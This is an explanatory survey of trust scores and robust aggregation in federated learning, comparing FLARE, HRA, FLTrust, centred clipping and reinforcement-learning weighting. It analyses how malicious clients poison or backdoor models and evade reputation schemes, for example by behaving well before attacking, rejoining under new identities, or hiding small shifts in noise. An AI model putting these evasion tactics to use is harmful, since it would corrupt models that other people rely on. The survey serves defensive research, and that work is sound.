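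Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use a version that forgets. Their system has no central server, so the participants test one another's updates. At least three of them check whether an update improves accuracy on separate parts of a public set of 5,000 images, and the majority decides whether the outcome $o$ is 1 or 0. The counts then change to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + o, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (1-o), \qquad \lambda = 0.95 .$$

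The forgetting factor $\lambda$ keeps the sum $\alpha+\beta$ from exceeding $1/(1-\lambda)=20$. Once the sum is close to 20, the rule is the same as an exponential moving average with $a=0.95$, and a client with a perfect record needs 14 bad outcomes to fall below 0.5. The two rules differ for newcomers. Three bad outcomes lower a new client's score from 0.5 to 0.33, 0.24 and then 0.19, whereas the moving average would lower it only to 0.43. The sum also shows how much evidence supports a score, so the system can distinguish a newcomer at 0.5 from an old client with a mixed record.

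In the long run, a beta reputation approaches the client's rate of good outcomes. Jia and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 machines in which unreliable participants fail 40% of the time. Honest participants ended with scores above 0.85 and unreliable ones with scores below 0.40, although the formula would put the unreliable ones above 0.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The scores took about 50 of the 100 training rounds to separate, and until then reputation weighting offered little protection, performing about as well as FedAvg.

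Another weakness of their published algorithm is that it updates reputations only after the participants have voted to accept the new shared model. If attackers damage the model so badly that the vote fails, they lose no reputation.

### Lowering a score faster than raising it

Both rules above are symmetric, in that good evidence repairs a score as fast as bad evidence damages it. FLARE's stated rule is asymmetric:

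$$R \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(R+0.05,\ 1) & \text{after benign behaviour} \\ \max(R-0.15,\ 0) & \text{after suspicious behaviour.} \end{cases}$$

One bad round cancels three good ones. A client's score falls from 1 to 0.40 after four bad rounds and to 0 after seven. It then takes 20 good rounds to return to 1.

On average, a client gains reputation only if it behaves well in more than three quarters of scored rounds. The adaptive attacker in Younesi and colleagues' tests behaves well in 70% of them, so it loses an average of 0.01 per scored round and would need about 50 to fall from 0.5 to 0. An honest client whose unusual data look suspicious 30% of the time declines at the same rate. Making penalties larger than rewards therefore makes false alarms more harmful, and is worthwhile only if the underlying signals rarely misjudge honest clients. Attackers can also plan their behaviour around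 the recovery rate.

### Two versions of FLARE's reputation

It isn't clear that FLARE's aggregation weights follow this rule at all. FLARE also computes a composite score, a weighted sum of its signals for consistency, distance and participation. The published algorithm combines the two as follows:

1. For each client selected in the round, the server computes the composite score and stores it as the client's reputation.
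2. It uses this reputation as the client's weight, leaving out clients below half of a threshold $\Theta$.
3. It then adds 0.05 to the reputation of every client at or above that cut-off and subtracts 0.15 from the rest, and saves the results for the next round.
4. In the next round it returns to step 1, which replaces the saved reputation of every selected client with a new composite score.

The composite score uses only the three signals, not the saved reputation. Read literally, then, the asymmetric rule affects only clients that sit out, about 90% of them in each round, and never changes the weight of a client that takes part. With $\Theta=0.5$, a client that scored 0.6 rises to 1 after sitting out eight rounds, while one that scored 0.2 falls to 0 after sitting out two.

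The two rules respond very differently to a sudden change. Suppose a client with a reputation of 1 produces a composite score of 0.2. The published algorithm excludes its update immediately and readmits the client as soon as the composite recovers. If the asymmetric rule set the weights, the client's reputation would drop to 0.85, and the client would be excluded only after six bad rounds.

Younesi and colleagues specify the starting value of 0.5, the two step sizes, the composite formula and the clipping of long updates, but not which number the server carries forward. In their experiments, removing what they call reputation decay lowered accuracy by 4.5% on average. That is a large effect for an adjustment that the next step overwrites. The decay might work by changing which clients are eligible for selection, or the code they tested might differ from the printed algorithm.

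The natural fix is to use the composite score to classify each round as good or bad, then apply the asymmetric rule to a reputation that is never overwritten. Another option is a moving average with two memory factors, such as 0.5 when the evidence is below the current score and 0.9 when it is above. One round of zero evidence would then cut a perfect score to 0.5, and the client would need 16 good rounds to get back to 0.9.

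The weights inside the composite score also depend on assumptions about attacks. FLARE gives more weight to signals that separate clients already considered suspicious from the others, which can reinforce an early mistake. It then checks whether past detections look like one of three attacks its designers listed: gradient scaling, label flipping, or an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour. If they do, it raises the weight of a particular signal without the operator having to name the attack in advance.

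FLARE's threshold adapts too:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{share of suspicious clients}.$$

If 30% of clients look suspicious early in training, while measured convergence is still zero, $\Theta$ falls to 0.35 and the cut-off for exclusion falls from 0.25 to 0.175. This prevents the server from discarding too many clients during an attack, but it also makes exclusion easier for attackers to avoid.

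### What a newcomer starts with

If every client starts training together with the same score, the starting value cancels out of the weights, but it matters for clients that join later. Among four clients with a score of 1, a newcomer at 0.5 gets 11.1% of the weight instead of 20%. With a moving average and $a=0.9$, the newcomer needs 16 good observations to reach 0.9, which takes about 160 rounds if the server selects it one round in ten. During that time the model learns less from the newcomer's data, which could be the only examples from a new hospital or a new kind of sensor.

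The deep Q-network method described below starts every client at 1, which removes this drawback but gives an attacker full weight from the start. It also gives any client whose score has fallen a reason to rejoin under another name. Ideally, a newcomer's score should be no higher than a persistent attacker's final score, but then honest newcomers begin with as little trust as known attackers.

FLARE and OpenCLAW-Nexus both start newcomers at 0.5 as a compromise. If 300 fake identities with scores of 0.5 join 1,000 honest participants with scores of 0.85, they are 23% of participants and hold 15% of the total reputation. Jia and colleagues therefore add a waiting period of 100 cycles, during which newcomers can't coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes. A server can also score a newcomer's updates for several rounds without adding them to the model. This delays the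 benefit of the newcomer's data but puts the model at no risk while evidence accumulates.

### Proportional weights, soft thresholds and exclusion

Rep-FedAvg, the aggregation rule in OpenCLAW-Nexus, is the basic trust-weighted average with the beta reputation as the score, so each client's weight is proportional to its data size multiplied by its reputation. Every update stays in the average, which protects honest clients that the server has misjudged. It also leaves bad clients with some permanent influence, because their evidence is rarely exactly 0. If the bad client in the five-client example produced evidence of 0.3, its score would settle there and it would keep 7% of the weight indefinitely. In the 1,000-machine test, a fifth of participants scored 0.40 and the rest scored 0.85. With those scores, the unreliable fifth would hold 10.5% of the weight.

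A soft threshold can bring a weight all the way to zero. In Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, or HRA, the server first finds the geometric median of the clients' models, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, then convert each model's distance $d$ from that point into a factor

$$\phi(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le T_{\text{low}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{T_{\text{high}} - d}{T_{\text{high}} - T_{\text{low}}} & T_{\text{low}} < d < T_{\text{high}} \\[4pt] 0 & d \ge T_{\text{high}}. \end{cases}$$

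A client's reputation $r$ is an exponential moving average of $\phi$, and its weight is proportional to $r\,\phi$. With thresholds of 3 and 7, a client at distance 5 gets $\phi=0.5$. If its reputation is 0.8, the product is 0.4, and it gets 9.1% of the total weight when the other four clients are fully trusted.

Multiplying by the current factor lets HRA cut a client's weight before its reputation falls. In the five-client example, evidence of 0 gives $\phi=0$, so the bad client has no weight from the first bad round. When it starts to look normal again, its reputation keeps its weight down. With a memory factor of 0.9, the client would return after seven bad rounds with 10.7% of the weight instead of 20%.

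Sheikhi and colleagues tested HRA and each of its two parts on a simple classifier for network traffic, with seven of the ten clients malicious. HRA reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the distance factor alone and 78.5% for reputation alone, the latter partly because reputation needs several rounds before it has any effect. This supports combining the two, but a geometric median has no general guarantee when most clients are malicious, so the result must depend on how these particular attackers behaved. The paper also describes all its comparisons with other methods as statistically significant, although its own table gives six of the nine a $p$-value above 0.05.

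HRA doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, and its designers call it attack-agnostic. However, its results depend heavily on the two thresholds, which the operator must set. With $T_{\text{low}}=3$, raising $T_{\text{high}}$ from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.6%. Thresholds of 10 and 20 gave 55.4%. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the high settings as too conservative towards honest clients, but by their formula a higher threshold is more lenient because it admits more distant updates. The thresholds have to fall between the distances of honest and malicious models. Sheikhi and colleagues chose theirs through preliminary experiments, but an operator who has never seen an attack can measure only the honest models' distances.

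FLARE combines proportional weights with exclusion, but the paper describes this in two ways. The text gives full weight to clients at or above $\Theta$, a weight of $R/\Theta$ to those between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$, and none to the rest. The algorithm uses $R$ itself above the cut-off. For one client alongside four with a score of 1, and $\Theta=0.5$, the rules give these shares:

| Client's score | Proportional | FLARE, as in the text | FLARE, as in the algorithm |
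|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.4 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

Under proportional weighting, low-scoring clients still have a small influence in every round. A hard cut-off prevents this, but a client near the boundary can be included in one round and excluded in the next. Exclusion can also become permanent by accident if the server stops asking an excluded client for updates, because the client then can't show that its updates have improved. The server should keep scoring some updates from excluded clients without aggregating them.

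Secure-CHG, the contribution-based method of Che and colleagues, also combines current evidence with history. It keeps an exponential moving average of each client's trust and uses it to modulate weights that are based on the client's contribution in the current round. It applies a filtering factor to relative contributions and a separate modulation rate to reputation. Che and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the moving average in their threat model, which includes an attacker that behaves well early in training and relies on its accumulated trust later.

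### Why long updates still need clipping

An update's effect on the model is its weight multiplied by its length. With $a=0.9$, a client that produces only bad evidence can offset its falling score by making each update about 11% longer than the last. After seven rounds, its update would need to be about 1.9 times its original length to have the same effect. Longer updates can't offset a score of exactly zero, but under proportional weighting scores only approach zero.

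HRA's thresholds limit length indirectly. With thresholds of 3 and 7, the product of $\phi$ and distance is at most about 3.1, and a client loses influence by moving further away once its distance exceeds 3.5. With thresholds of 10 and 20, the maximum is 10. This difference may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Rep-FedAvg doesn't limit the length of updates at aggregation. Clients do clip the gradient of each training example as part of a privacy method, but a malicious client can skip this step, so a length limit protects the model only if the server enforces it. The attack in Jia and colleagues' main comparison reverses updates without lengthening them, so their result of 72.6% accuracy with 20% attackers doesn't test this weakness. The private version of FLARE also leaves clipping to the clients.

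FLARE's standard version limits the length of each update to the median length in the round. This shortens almost half of all updates even when every client is honest, including updates from clients whose data the model has more to learn from. A limit somewhat above the median would affect fewer honest clients and still prevent an attacker from gaining much by sending longer updates.

### Learning when to raise or lower a score

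All the rules so far use hand-chosen step sizes and thresholds. Reinforcement learning can choose them from experience. A controller on the server tries different weights, receives a reward after each round, and learns which decisions lead to more reward over time.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* uses a controller that can increase, reduce or hold a client's trust score. The server measures the direction and length of each client's update and its effect on validation accuracy, then uses these three signals to update a belief, the probability that the client is malicious. If the belief starts at 20% and an observation is three times as likely to come from a malicious client as from an honest one, the belief rises to 43%. A second such observation raises it to 69%. The deep Q-network, a neural network, uses the signals and beliefs for all clients to estimate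 the long-term reward of each action.

This belief has no forgetting factor. After ten observations that each favour honesty by three to one, it takes ten equally strong observations of the opposite kind just to return the belief to its starting value of 20%. The update therefore suits clients that are always honest or always malicious better than clients whose behaviour changes.

The reward in each round is

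$$c_1 P + c_2 M - c_3 B - c_4 S,$$

where $P$ is accuracy on the server's validation data, $M$ measures how correctly the controller penalises malicious clients, $B$ measures unnecessary reductions for honest ones, and $S$ is the attack's success rate. Computing $M$ and $B$ requires knowing which clients are malicious, and computing $S$ for a backdoor requires inputs with the attacker's trigger. An operator would have to train the controller in a simulation with known attackers. The belief update also needs an estimate of how likely each signal is when a client is malicious. The threat model is therefore present in both the simulation and the probabilities, even though the final trust score doesn't mention it.

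The results are weak evidence that the method detects malicious clients. In a test with ten clients, half of them taking part in each round and 20% malicious, the controller reached 61.5% accuracy on an image dataset with ten classes. Controllers that used simpler learning methods or acted at random reached about 16%. But the backdoor still worked 41.3% of the time, compared with 36.1% under the random controller. The measure of separation between malicious and honest clients was 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The weaker controllers may also have failed for a reason unrelated to attacks, because reducing scores at random shrinks the whole model when the weights aren't rescaled.

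*FedMHAR* can weight clients without identifying the malicious ones. Each client reports its validation accuracy, training loss and gradient size, and the server adds the client's share of the data. A controller then draws a trial weight between 0 and 2 for every client. The server builds a temporary model with these weights and measures its validation accuracy. It subtracts a penalty for very uneven weights, uses the result as the reward and discards the temporary model.

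The server sets the actual weights more cautiously. It calculates a trust score for each client by blending the controller's average preference with a fixed rule that favours clients reporting high accuracy, then smoothing the result over rounds. Each score starts at $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients, and cannot fall below a minimum. The final weight is 85% trust score and 15% data share, so each of five clients with equal amounts of data gets at least 3% from its data share alone. The server also sends each client its trust score, which makes clients with higher scores learn faster and keeps those with lower scores closer to the shared model.

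On a dataset of physiotherapy exercises, this raised average accuracy to 79.7%, from 78.1% with FedAvg. More notably, the standard deviation over five runs fell from 4.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The controller updates only every third round, or about 16 times in a 50-round run, so much of this stability could come from the fixed preference for accurate clients and the smoothing rather than from the controller.

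FedMHAR is designed for sensors of uneven quality, and its inputs suit that purpose better than defence against malicious clients. The controller relies on self-reported figures and validation accuracy, so it can miss both false reports and backdoors. A malicious client can also ignore the instruction to stay close to the shared model.

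## Which assumptions a trust score cannot do without

Papers on trust scores often list as an advantage that a method doesn't need to know the attack. This can mean that nobody tuned the score to one particular attack, that the operator doesn't have to estimate how many clients are malicious, or that the score needs no threat model at all. The first two claims are fair for many methods, but the third is much stronger, and several theorems count against it.

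### Three claims that sound alike

Krum's guarantee holds whatever vectors the bad clients send, but the operator has to supply the number of bad clients, $f$. FLTrust doesn't need that number, though Cao and colleagues still describe their attacker in detail. The attacker can add fake clients or take over genuine ones, send any update, and, in the strongest version, see every client's data, but it can't compromise the server.

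Sheikhi and colleagues make only the first two claims for HRA, and they concede that a strategic attacker might build up trust and then attack selectively. They contrast HRA with FoolsGold, an older defence designed only for attacks in which one person runs many fake clients. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, so it does little against a single malicious client.

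| Method | Refers to particular attacks? | Needs the number of attackers? | What it assumes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | No | Yes | Honest majority |
| Median | No | No | Honest majority |
| FLTrust | No | No | Clean server data, honest server |
| HRA | No | No | Honest updates lie near a common centre |
| FLARE | Yes, three | No | Fewer than half bad, no forged identities |
| Tri-LLM | No | No | Clients report their losses honestly |

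### Why the server has to remember who sent what

The best theoretical argument for keeping a record of each client is Theorem II in *Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues. It concerns permutation-invariant rules, whose result stays the same if the clients' names are shuffled separately in every round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum have this property. So does a server that stores its own past aggregates, because they contain no record of who sent what.

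For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the error after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $x^\star$ the best model, $\delta$ the share of malicious clients, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest client's gradient. The strong convexity $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The right-hand side doesn't contain the number of rounds $t$, so longer training can't remove the error. The error also doesn't depend on non-IID data, since all honest clients in the theorem draw from the same distribution. The theorem does require a fairly large number of malicious clients, $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$, where $n$ is the total number of clients. For 200 rounds, that means at least 26 malicious clients.

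Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that look the same to the server but have different correct answers. Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter $x$.

- **All clients honest.** A client's gradient is usually $x$, but 4% of the time it is $x-5$. The average gradient is $x-0.2$, so the best value of $x$ is 0.2.
- **24 clients malicious.** Every honest client's gradient is always $x$, so the best value is 0. In each round a few of the malicious clients, four on average, send $x-5$.

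In both cases the server receives about 96 copies of $x$ and four of $x-5$. A rule that ignores which client sent which update must return the same answer in both cases, but no single answer is right for both. The midpoint, 0.1, is wrong by 0.1 in each case.

A record of which client sent each update shows the difference. After 100 rounds with only honest clients, each client has sent $x-5$ about four times. If 24 malicious clients take equal turns instead, each has sent it about 17 times and the other 76 have never sent it.

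Real attacks exploit the same weakness by hiding small changes within the normal noise. Suppose 20 of 100 clients shift their gradients by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction every round. This moves the average by only 0.06 standard deviations, less than its random variation of about 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 6 standard deviations, while the random variation partly cancels out and reaches only about 1.

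### Worker momentum and centred clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. In worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its own gradients $g_i^t$ instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}.$$

Averaging reduces random noise but not a steady shift. If the noise is independent from round to round, $\beta=0.9$ reduces its standard deviation to 23% of the original, and $\beta=0.99$ reduces it to 7%. The shift of 0.3 standard deviations of the original noise therefore becomes 1.3 standard deviations of the averaged noise with $\beta=0.9$ and 4.2 with $\beta=0.99$, making the shift much easier to notice.

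The method doesn't require malicious clients to calculate their momentum honestly. It works because honest clients' vectors move closer together, which leaves less room to hide a harmful one.

Centred clipping then limits how far any client can pull the result. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate $v$ and adds the average of the clients' clipped deviations from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

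The clipping radius $\tau$ is the largest deviation that counts in full. If clients A, B and C again send +1.0, +1.2 and −10, the previous aggregate was +1.0, and $\tau=0.5$, then the deviations are 0, +0.2 and −11. Clipping changes the last one to −0.5, so the new aggregate is $1.0 - 0.3/3 = 0.9$. The aggregate would also be 0.9 if C sent −90.

With these two parts, the average squared gradient, which is zero where training has nothing left to improve, falls roughly as

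$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

over $T$ rounds. It approaches zero as training continues, which Theorem II rules out for methods that ignore names.

The guarantee for centred clipping covers a malicious share of at most 10%, although the method performed well in experiments with 5 or even 11 malicious clients out of 25. The step size and momentum in the theorem depend on $\delta$, so an operator who wants the guarantee still has to estimate the share of attackers. The theory also assumes that every client takes part in every round, which is plausible for twenty hospitals but not for phones.

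Karimireddy and colleagues say that centred clipping also works with secure aggregation. Each clipped deviation depends only on one client's vector and the shared starting point, so clients could clip their own updates and the server would need only the sum. But a malicious client could skip the clipping, so the server would need a way to verify the clipping without seeing the update.

### Why a record of scores may not help

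Theorem II shows that a server without a record of its clients can't remove this error, but it doesn't show that any particular record is enough to remove it. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a server that always gives client 1 all the weight, because that rule isn't permutation-invariant, even though the server fails completely if client 1 is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues mention heuristic scoring rules among the methods that aren't subject to the bound, but they prove no guarantee for them. They also object that reputation schemes need all clients to report correct statistics. That objection applies to scores based on self-reported loss, but not to scores that the server calculates from the updates.

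HRA has a memory but can still make the same error. In the example with 100 clients, the geometric median lies at the common update, and the rare updates, based on the gradient $x-5$, are all equally far from it. If that distance is above HRA's upper threshold, the server discards every rare update. This is right when malicious clients sent them, but when everyone is honest, training ends at 0 instead of 0.2. If the distance is below the lower threshold, every rare update counts in full, so if malicious clients sent them, the model ends up at 0.2 when it should be at 0. HRA's reputations don't help because they depend on the same thresholds.

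HRA handles small shifts less well. It gives any update within the lower threshold a perfect score, so a client that shifts its updates slightly in every round keeps a reputation of 1. HRA scores each round before averaging, whereas worker momentum averages the updates first, which lets small shifts build up until they are visible.

FLARE could use the second approach with little extra work. It already stores a moving average of each client's updates, but it compares that average only with the same client's next update, so a steady shift looks like consistency. Comparing the clients' moving averages with one another would expose the shift. With non-IID data, though, honest clients' averages also differ, and the server would need to know by how much.

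### When the set of bad clients changes

All of this assumes that the same clients are bad throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues point out in Remark 3 that if a different group of clients may be bad in each round, the bound in Theorem II applies to every algorithm, including those with a memory. In the example, the attacker could pick four new clients at random in each round. After 100 rounds, every client would have sent $x-5$ about four times, just as if they were all honest.

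A trust score needs persistent identities, because if an attacker can discard a name after each bad update, the server's records are no use for predicting future rounds. The server also has to see each client often enough. A malicious client in the example sends a bad gradient about once in six rounds, so after the server has seen it only twice, it still has a 69% chance of a clean record.

The theory assumes a fixed set of bad clients, but it allows a malicious client to act honestly for as long as it likes, and it treats a client that someone takes over in round 50 as bad from the start. It therefore counts every client that is ever bad. If an attacker takes over five new clients out of 100 every 20 rounds and releases the previous five, only 5% are bad at any time, but half have been bad by round 200.

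Unlike momentum with clipping, a reputation also requires the assumption that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, because it gives more influence to clients with a good past. Younesi and colleagues assume that a client's reliability changes over time, and they criticise methods that treat it as fixed. Both assumptions can hold if clients change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect the observations the score needs. If clients change faster, the score describes how they used to behave.

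### An honest majority or a trusted reference

A server can't tell which of two groups of clients is honest from their messages alone, even with perfect records. Suppose half the clients always send one value and the other half always send another. Every client is consistent over time and agrees with the rest of its group, so the server has no basis for favouring either group. Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument to show that the error of any aggregation rule can be unlimited once more than half of the clients are malicious. The server needs either a reason to believe that most clients are honest or some information that doesn't come from the clients.

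FLTrust takes the second option with its root dataset. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any number of malicious clients, the distance between the trained model $w^t$ and the best model $w^\star$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\lVert w^t - w^\star\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0 - w^\star\rVert + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\rho}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the effect of the starting model disappears. The second term remains no matter how long training lasts. Its main component, $\Delta_1$, is proportional to $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a root dataset of $|D_0|$ examples, so using four times as many examples halves $\Delta_1$.

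This guarantee has limited use. For the 431,000-parameter network mentioned earlier and 100 root examples, $\Delta_1$ is about 124 times the constant that describes gradient noise, so the limit is far too loose to be informative. The proof also requires that root and client data come from the same distribution and that the loss be strongly convex, which it isn't for neural networks. The limit is the same whether none or all of the clients are malicious, so it shows that malicious clients can do only limited damage, but not that honest clients' data improved the model. The better evidence for FLTrust comes from experiments.

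Theorem II doesn't apply to FLTrust, even though FLTrust treats each round separately and ignores clients' names, because the server has its own data, called the root dataset. The theorem defines a rule's output as a function of the clients' gradients alone, and its proof depends on the server having no other evidence. In the example, suppose the server has 100 clean training examples and each one gives one gradient. If all clients are honest, about four of those examples should give $x-5$, and the chance that none does is only 1.7%. If the rare gradients come from attackers, none of the examples will give $x-5$. The server can therefore usually tell the two cases apart without any history. The size and quality of the root dataset then limit accuracy instead.

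The choice between assuming an honest majority and relying on a root dataset depends on which assumption the operator can check. An honest majority is plausible among twenty hospitals that have signed a contract, but not among users of an app that anyone can install, because an attacker may be able to create clients easily. A root dataset removes the need for an honest majority but has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type with its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset. Those employees may not type like Google's users, and a score based on their data would favour users who type like them.

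### When honest clients hold different data

With non-IID data, some error is unavoidable even if client identities persist and most clients are honest. Suppose the loss is squared distance, and 80 clients have data for which the best value of a parameter is 0, while 20 have data for which it is 5. If all of them are honest, the best shared value is the average, which is 1. If the 20 are malicious and only pretend to have such data, the best value is 0. The server receives the same messages from the same clients in every round either way, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, however much history it has. Whatever value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

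An attacker can get away with more when honest clients differ more from one another. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents attacks that exploit these differences and get past defences built for identical data. Its remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Each average combines updates from several clients, so the averages tend to differ less than the original updates.

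*Fixing by Mixing* identifies two weaknesses in bucketing, which averages updates in random groups of $s$. First, an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between updates at all, whatever the value of $s$ and even without attackers. Malicious clients can do the most damage in those rounds. Second, bucketing can multiply the share of bad inputs by $s$, because one malicious client is enough to corrupt a whole group. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, groups of two can leave 20 of the 50 averages corrupted, or 40%. Groups of three can leave about 60% corrupted, so the honest averages are no longer a majority. The paper's alternative averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead of with randomly chosen updates, and in its experiments this gave a consistently better estimate of the honest average.

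Neither method can separate the 20 unusual clients from 20 impostors. The operator needs outside knowledge to tell them apart, such as a root dataset that includes some of the unusual data, or confirmation by phone from the hospital.

### The assumptions inside FLARE, HRA and Tri-LLM

FLARE's threat model allows malicious clients to work together. It assumes that fewer than half of all clients are "malicious or unreliable", which is stricter than limiting malicious clients alone. If 40% of phones have poor connections, the assumption holds only if fewer than another 10% are malicious.

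FLARE also adjusts its weighting for the three attacks its designers listed. It doubles the importance of the distance signal for gradient scaling. It doubles the importance of participation and response times for an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour. For label flipping, it multiplies the importance of consistency by 1.8.

As printed, though, these rules have very little effect. A signal's starting importance is the variance of its scores multiplied by the gap between trusted and suspicious clients' average scores. A variance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.5, for example, give 0.025. A softmax then converts the three signals' values into weights that add up to one, which removes most of the differences between such small numbers. If all three signals start at 0.025, each has a weight of 33.3%, and doubling one of them raises its weight to only 33.9%. FLARE may therefore be less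 tuned to named attacks than its design suggests.

HRA does not specify which attacks it defends against, but it works only if bad updates lie far from the geometric median and honest ones lie near it. The attacks that Sheikhi and colleagues simulated fit this assumption because all of them can move a model a long way. The attacks added random noise to the model, reversed and amplified the update, added a fixed vector to represent a backdoor, or added large disturbances to represent a Sybil attack. Success against all of them is weaker evidence that HRA is attack-agnostic than success against more varied attacks would be.

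Honest updates don't always lie near the median either. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any attackers, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Models trained with rules based on the median or geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, because they learned only the two most common digits. HRA uses the geometric median only as a reference point, so it wouldn't necessarily fail like this, but with tight thresholds it could reduce the weight of clients whose updates come from the rarer digits.

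*Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* claims less for its trust score. The method trains a network attack detector, using descriptions from three language models to recognise kinds of attack the clients have no examples of. Each client's trust is a smoothed version of $1/(L_i+\varepsilon)$, where $L_i$ is the loss the client reports and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The paper states that this assumes honest reports and "does not provide a full Byzantine-robust guarantee". It describes the score as a way to reduce the effect of differences in the clients' data, drift and partial compromise.

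However, Tri-LLM also claims that its score limits the effect of poisoned updates "unless a majority of clients are simultaneously compromised". This is false because a single dishonest client can take almost all the weight by reporting zero loss, as in FedAgain. Smoothing only delays this. Tri-LLM is therefore best understood as a way to weight honest clients by reliability.

### The case for leaving the attacker unspecified

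Ordinary faults are the clearest reason to build a score without first deciding who the attacker is. Younesi and colleagues mention intermittent connections, unstable computing environments and devices of uneven quality, and any large system will have some of these even if nobody attacks it. A miscalibrated sensor also tends to stay miscalibrated, so its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, as a reputation score requires.

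A detailed threat model can also be wrong. Suppose an operator expects at most 10 of 100 clients to be malicious and sets the trimmed mean to discard the ten largest and ten smallest values. If 20 clients each send an enormous value, ten of these remain among the 80 values averaged and can move the result as far as the attacker likes. A score that reacts to the damage doesn't depend on an estimate of how many clients are malicious. It might also catch an attack that nobody has thought of, if the attack affects something the score measures.

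Clients often send unusual updates for different reasons. Among 100 clients, an attacker might control five, ten might have faulty sensors, and 15 might hold rare but valuable data. The server can combine updates without distinguishing attackers from faulty sensors, because reducing the weight of a harmful update helps in both cases. The operator needs that distinction later, to decide whether to ban a client or repair its sensor. The cause also matters for the 15 clients with rare data, because reducing their weight makes the model worse.

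These arguments justify leaving out the attacker's motive and method. They don't remove the need to state what the score depends on. For a score that uses validation loss and agreement between clients, an operator might write:

> At most 20 of our 100 registered clients will ever send harmful updates. Nobody can register twice. The server will observe each client at least 30 times and will measure every signal itself. Harmful updates will either raise the loss on our validation data or differ from most other updates more than honest clients' updates do.

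This is a threat model even though it does not specify an attack. Before training starts, the operator can check the registration process and the number of observations, and can run a trial with known clients to measure how much honest updates differ. The limit of 20 still depends on judgement about who has joined and how easily someone could take over their devices.

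## Scoring honest clients whose data change or are unusual

A trial with known clients shows only how much honest updates differed during the trial. A month later, one hospital may have a new scanner, another may be in flu season, and a third may be treating a disease that none of the others see. All three are honest, but the trust score can give each of them less weight for a different reason.

### What each signal shows

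The table assumes that the other clients' data stay the same.

| What happens to the client | Loss on the server's data | Agreement with others | Consistency with its own past | Participation and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden lasting change | Rises if the server's data lack the new conditions | Falls and stays low | Falls, then recovers | Normal |
| Gradual drift | Rises slowly | Falls slowly | Stays high | Normal |
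| Recurring season | Rises in season | Falls in season | Falls at each turn | Normal |
| Temporary fault | Rises until the repair | Falls until the repair | Can fall twice | Often irregular |
| Permanently rare data | Depends on what the server's data include | Always low | High | Normal |

Consistency recovers after a sudden change because the average of the client's past updates moves towards its new ones. For example, if a client's updates have always pointed the same way, FLARE's consistency signal is 1. If its new updates are perpendicular to the old ones, and the average keeps 0.7 of its old value each time, the signal drops to 0.70 and then 0.61, and rises to 0.84 by the sixth observation. A temporary fault can cause two such drops if it lasts long enough to become the client's normal behaviour, because the repair then looks like another break with the past.

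Gradual drift barely affects consistency. If a client's updates turn by 5 degrees at each observation, their similarity to the same moving average stays at about 0.96, even though after 18 observations they are perpendicular to their original direction.

When a client is scored on its agreement with other clients, its score depends on how many of them have data that changed. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) studies changes that reach clients at different times, as when a news event alters which word people type next. If five of 100 clients have changed, scoring by agreement lowers the scores of those five, but once 95 have changed, it lowers the scores of the remaining five, even if their old data still describe their users correctly.

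### Changed inputs and changed answers

Whether a client should lose weight also depends on what changed. Peng and Tang (2025), in *FedDAA*, separate three sources of drift, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label:

- **Virtual drift** changes the inputs, $P(x)$. A new scanner produces darker images, but the diagnosis for each patient stays the same.
- **Label drift** changes how common each label is, $P(y)$. More patients have flu in winter.
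- **Real drift** changes which label is correct for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$. A hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria, so the same image now gets a different label.

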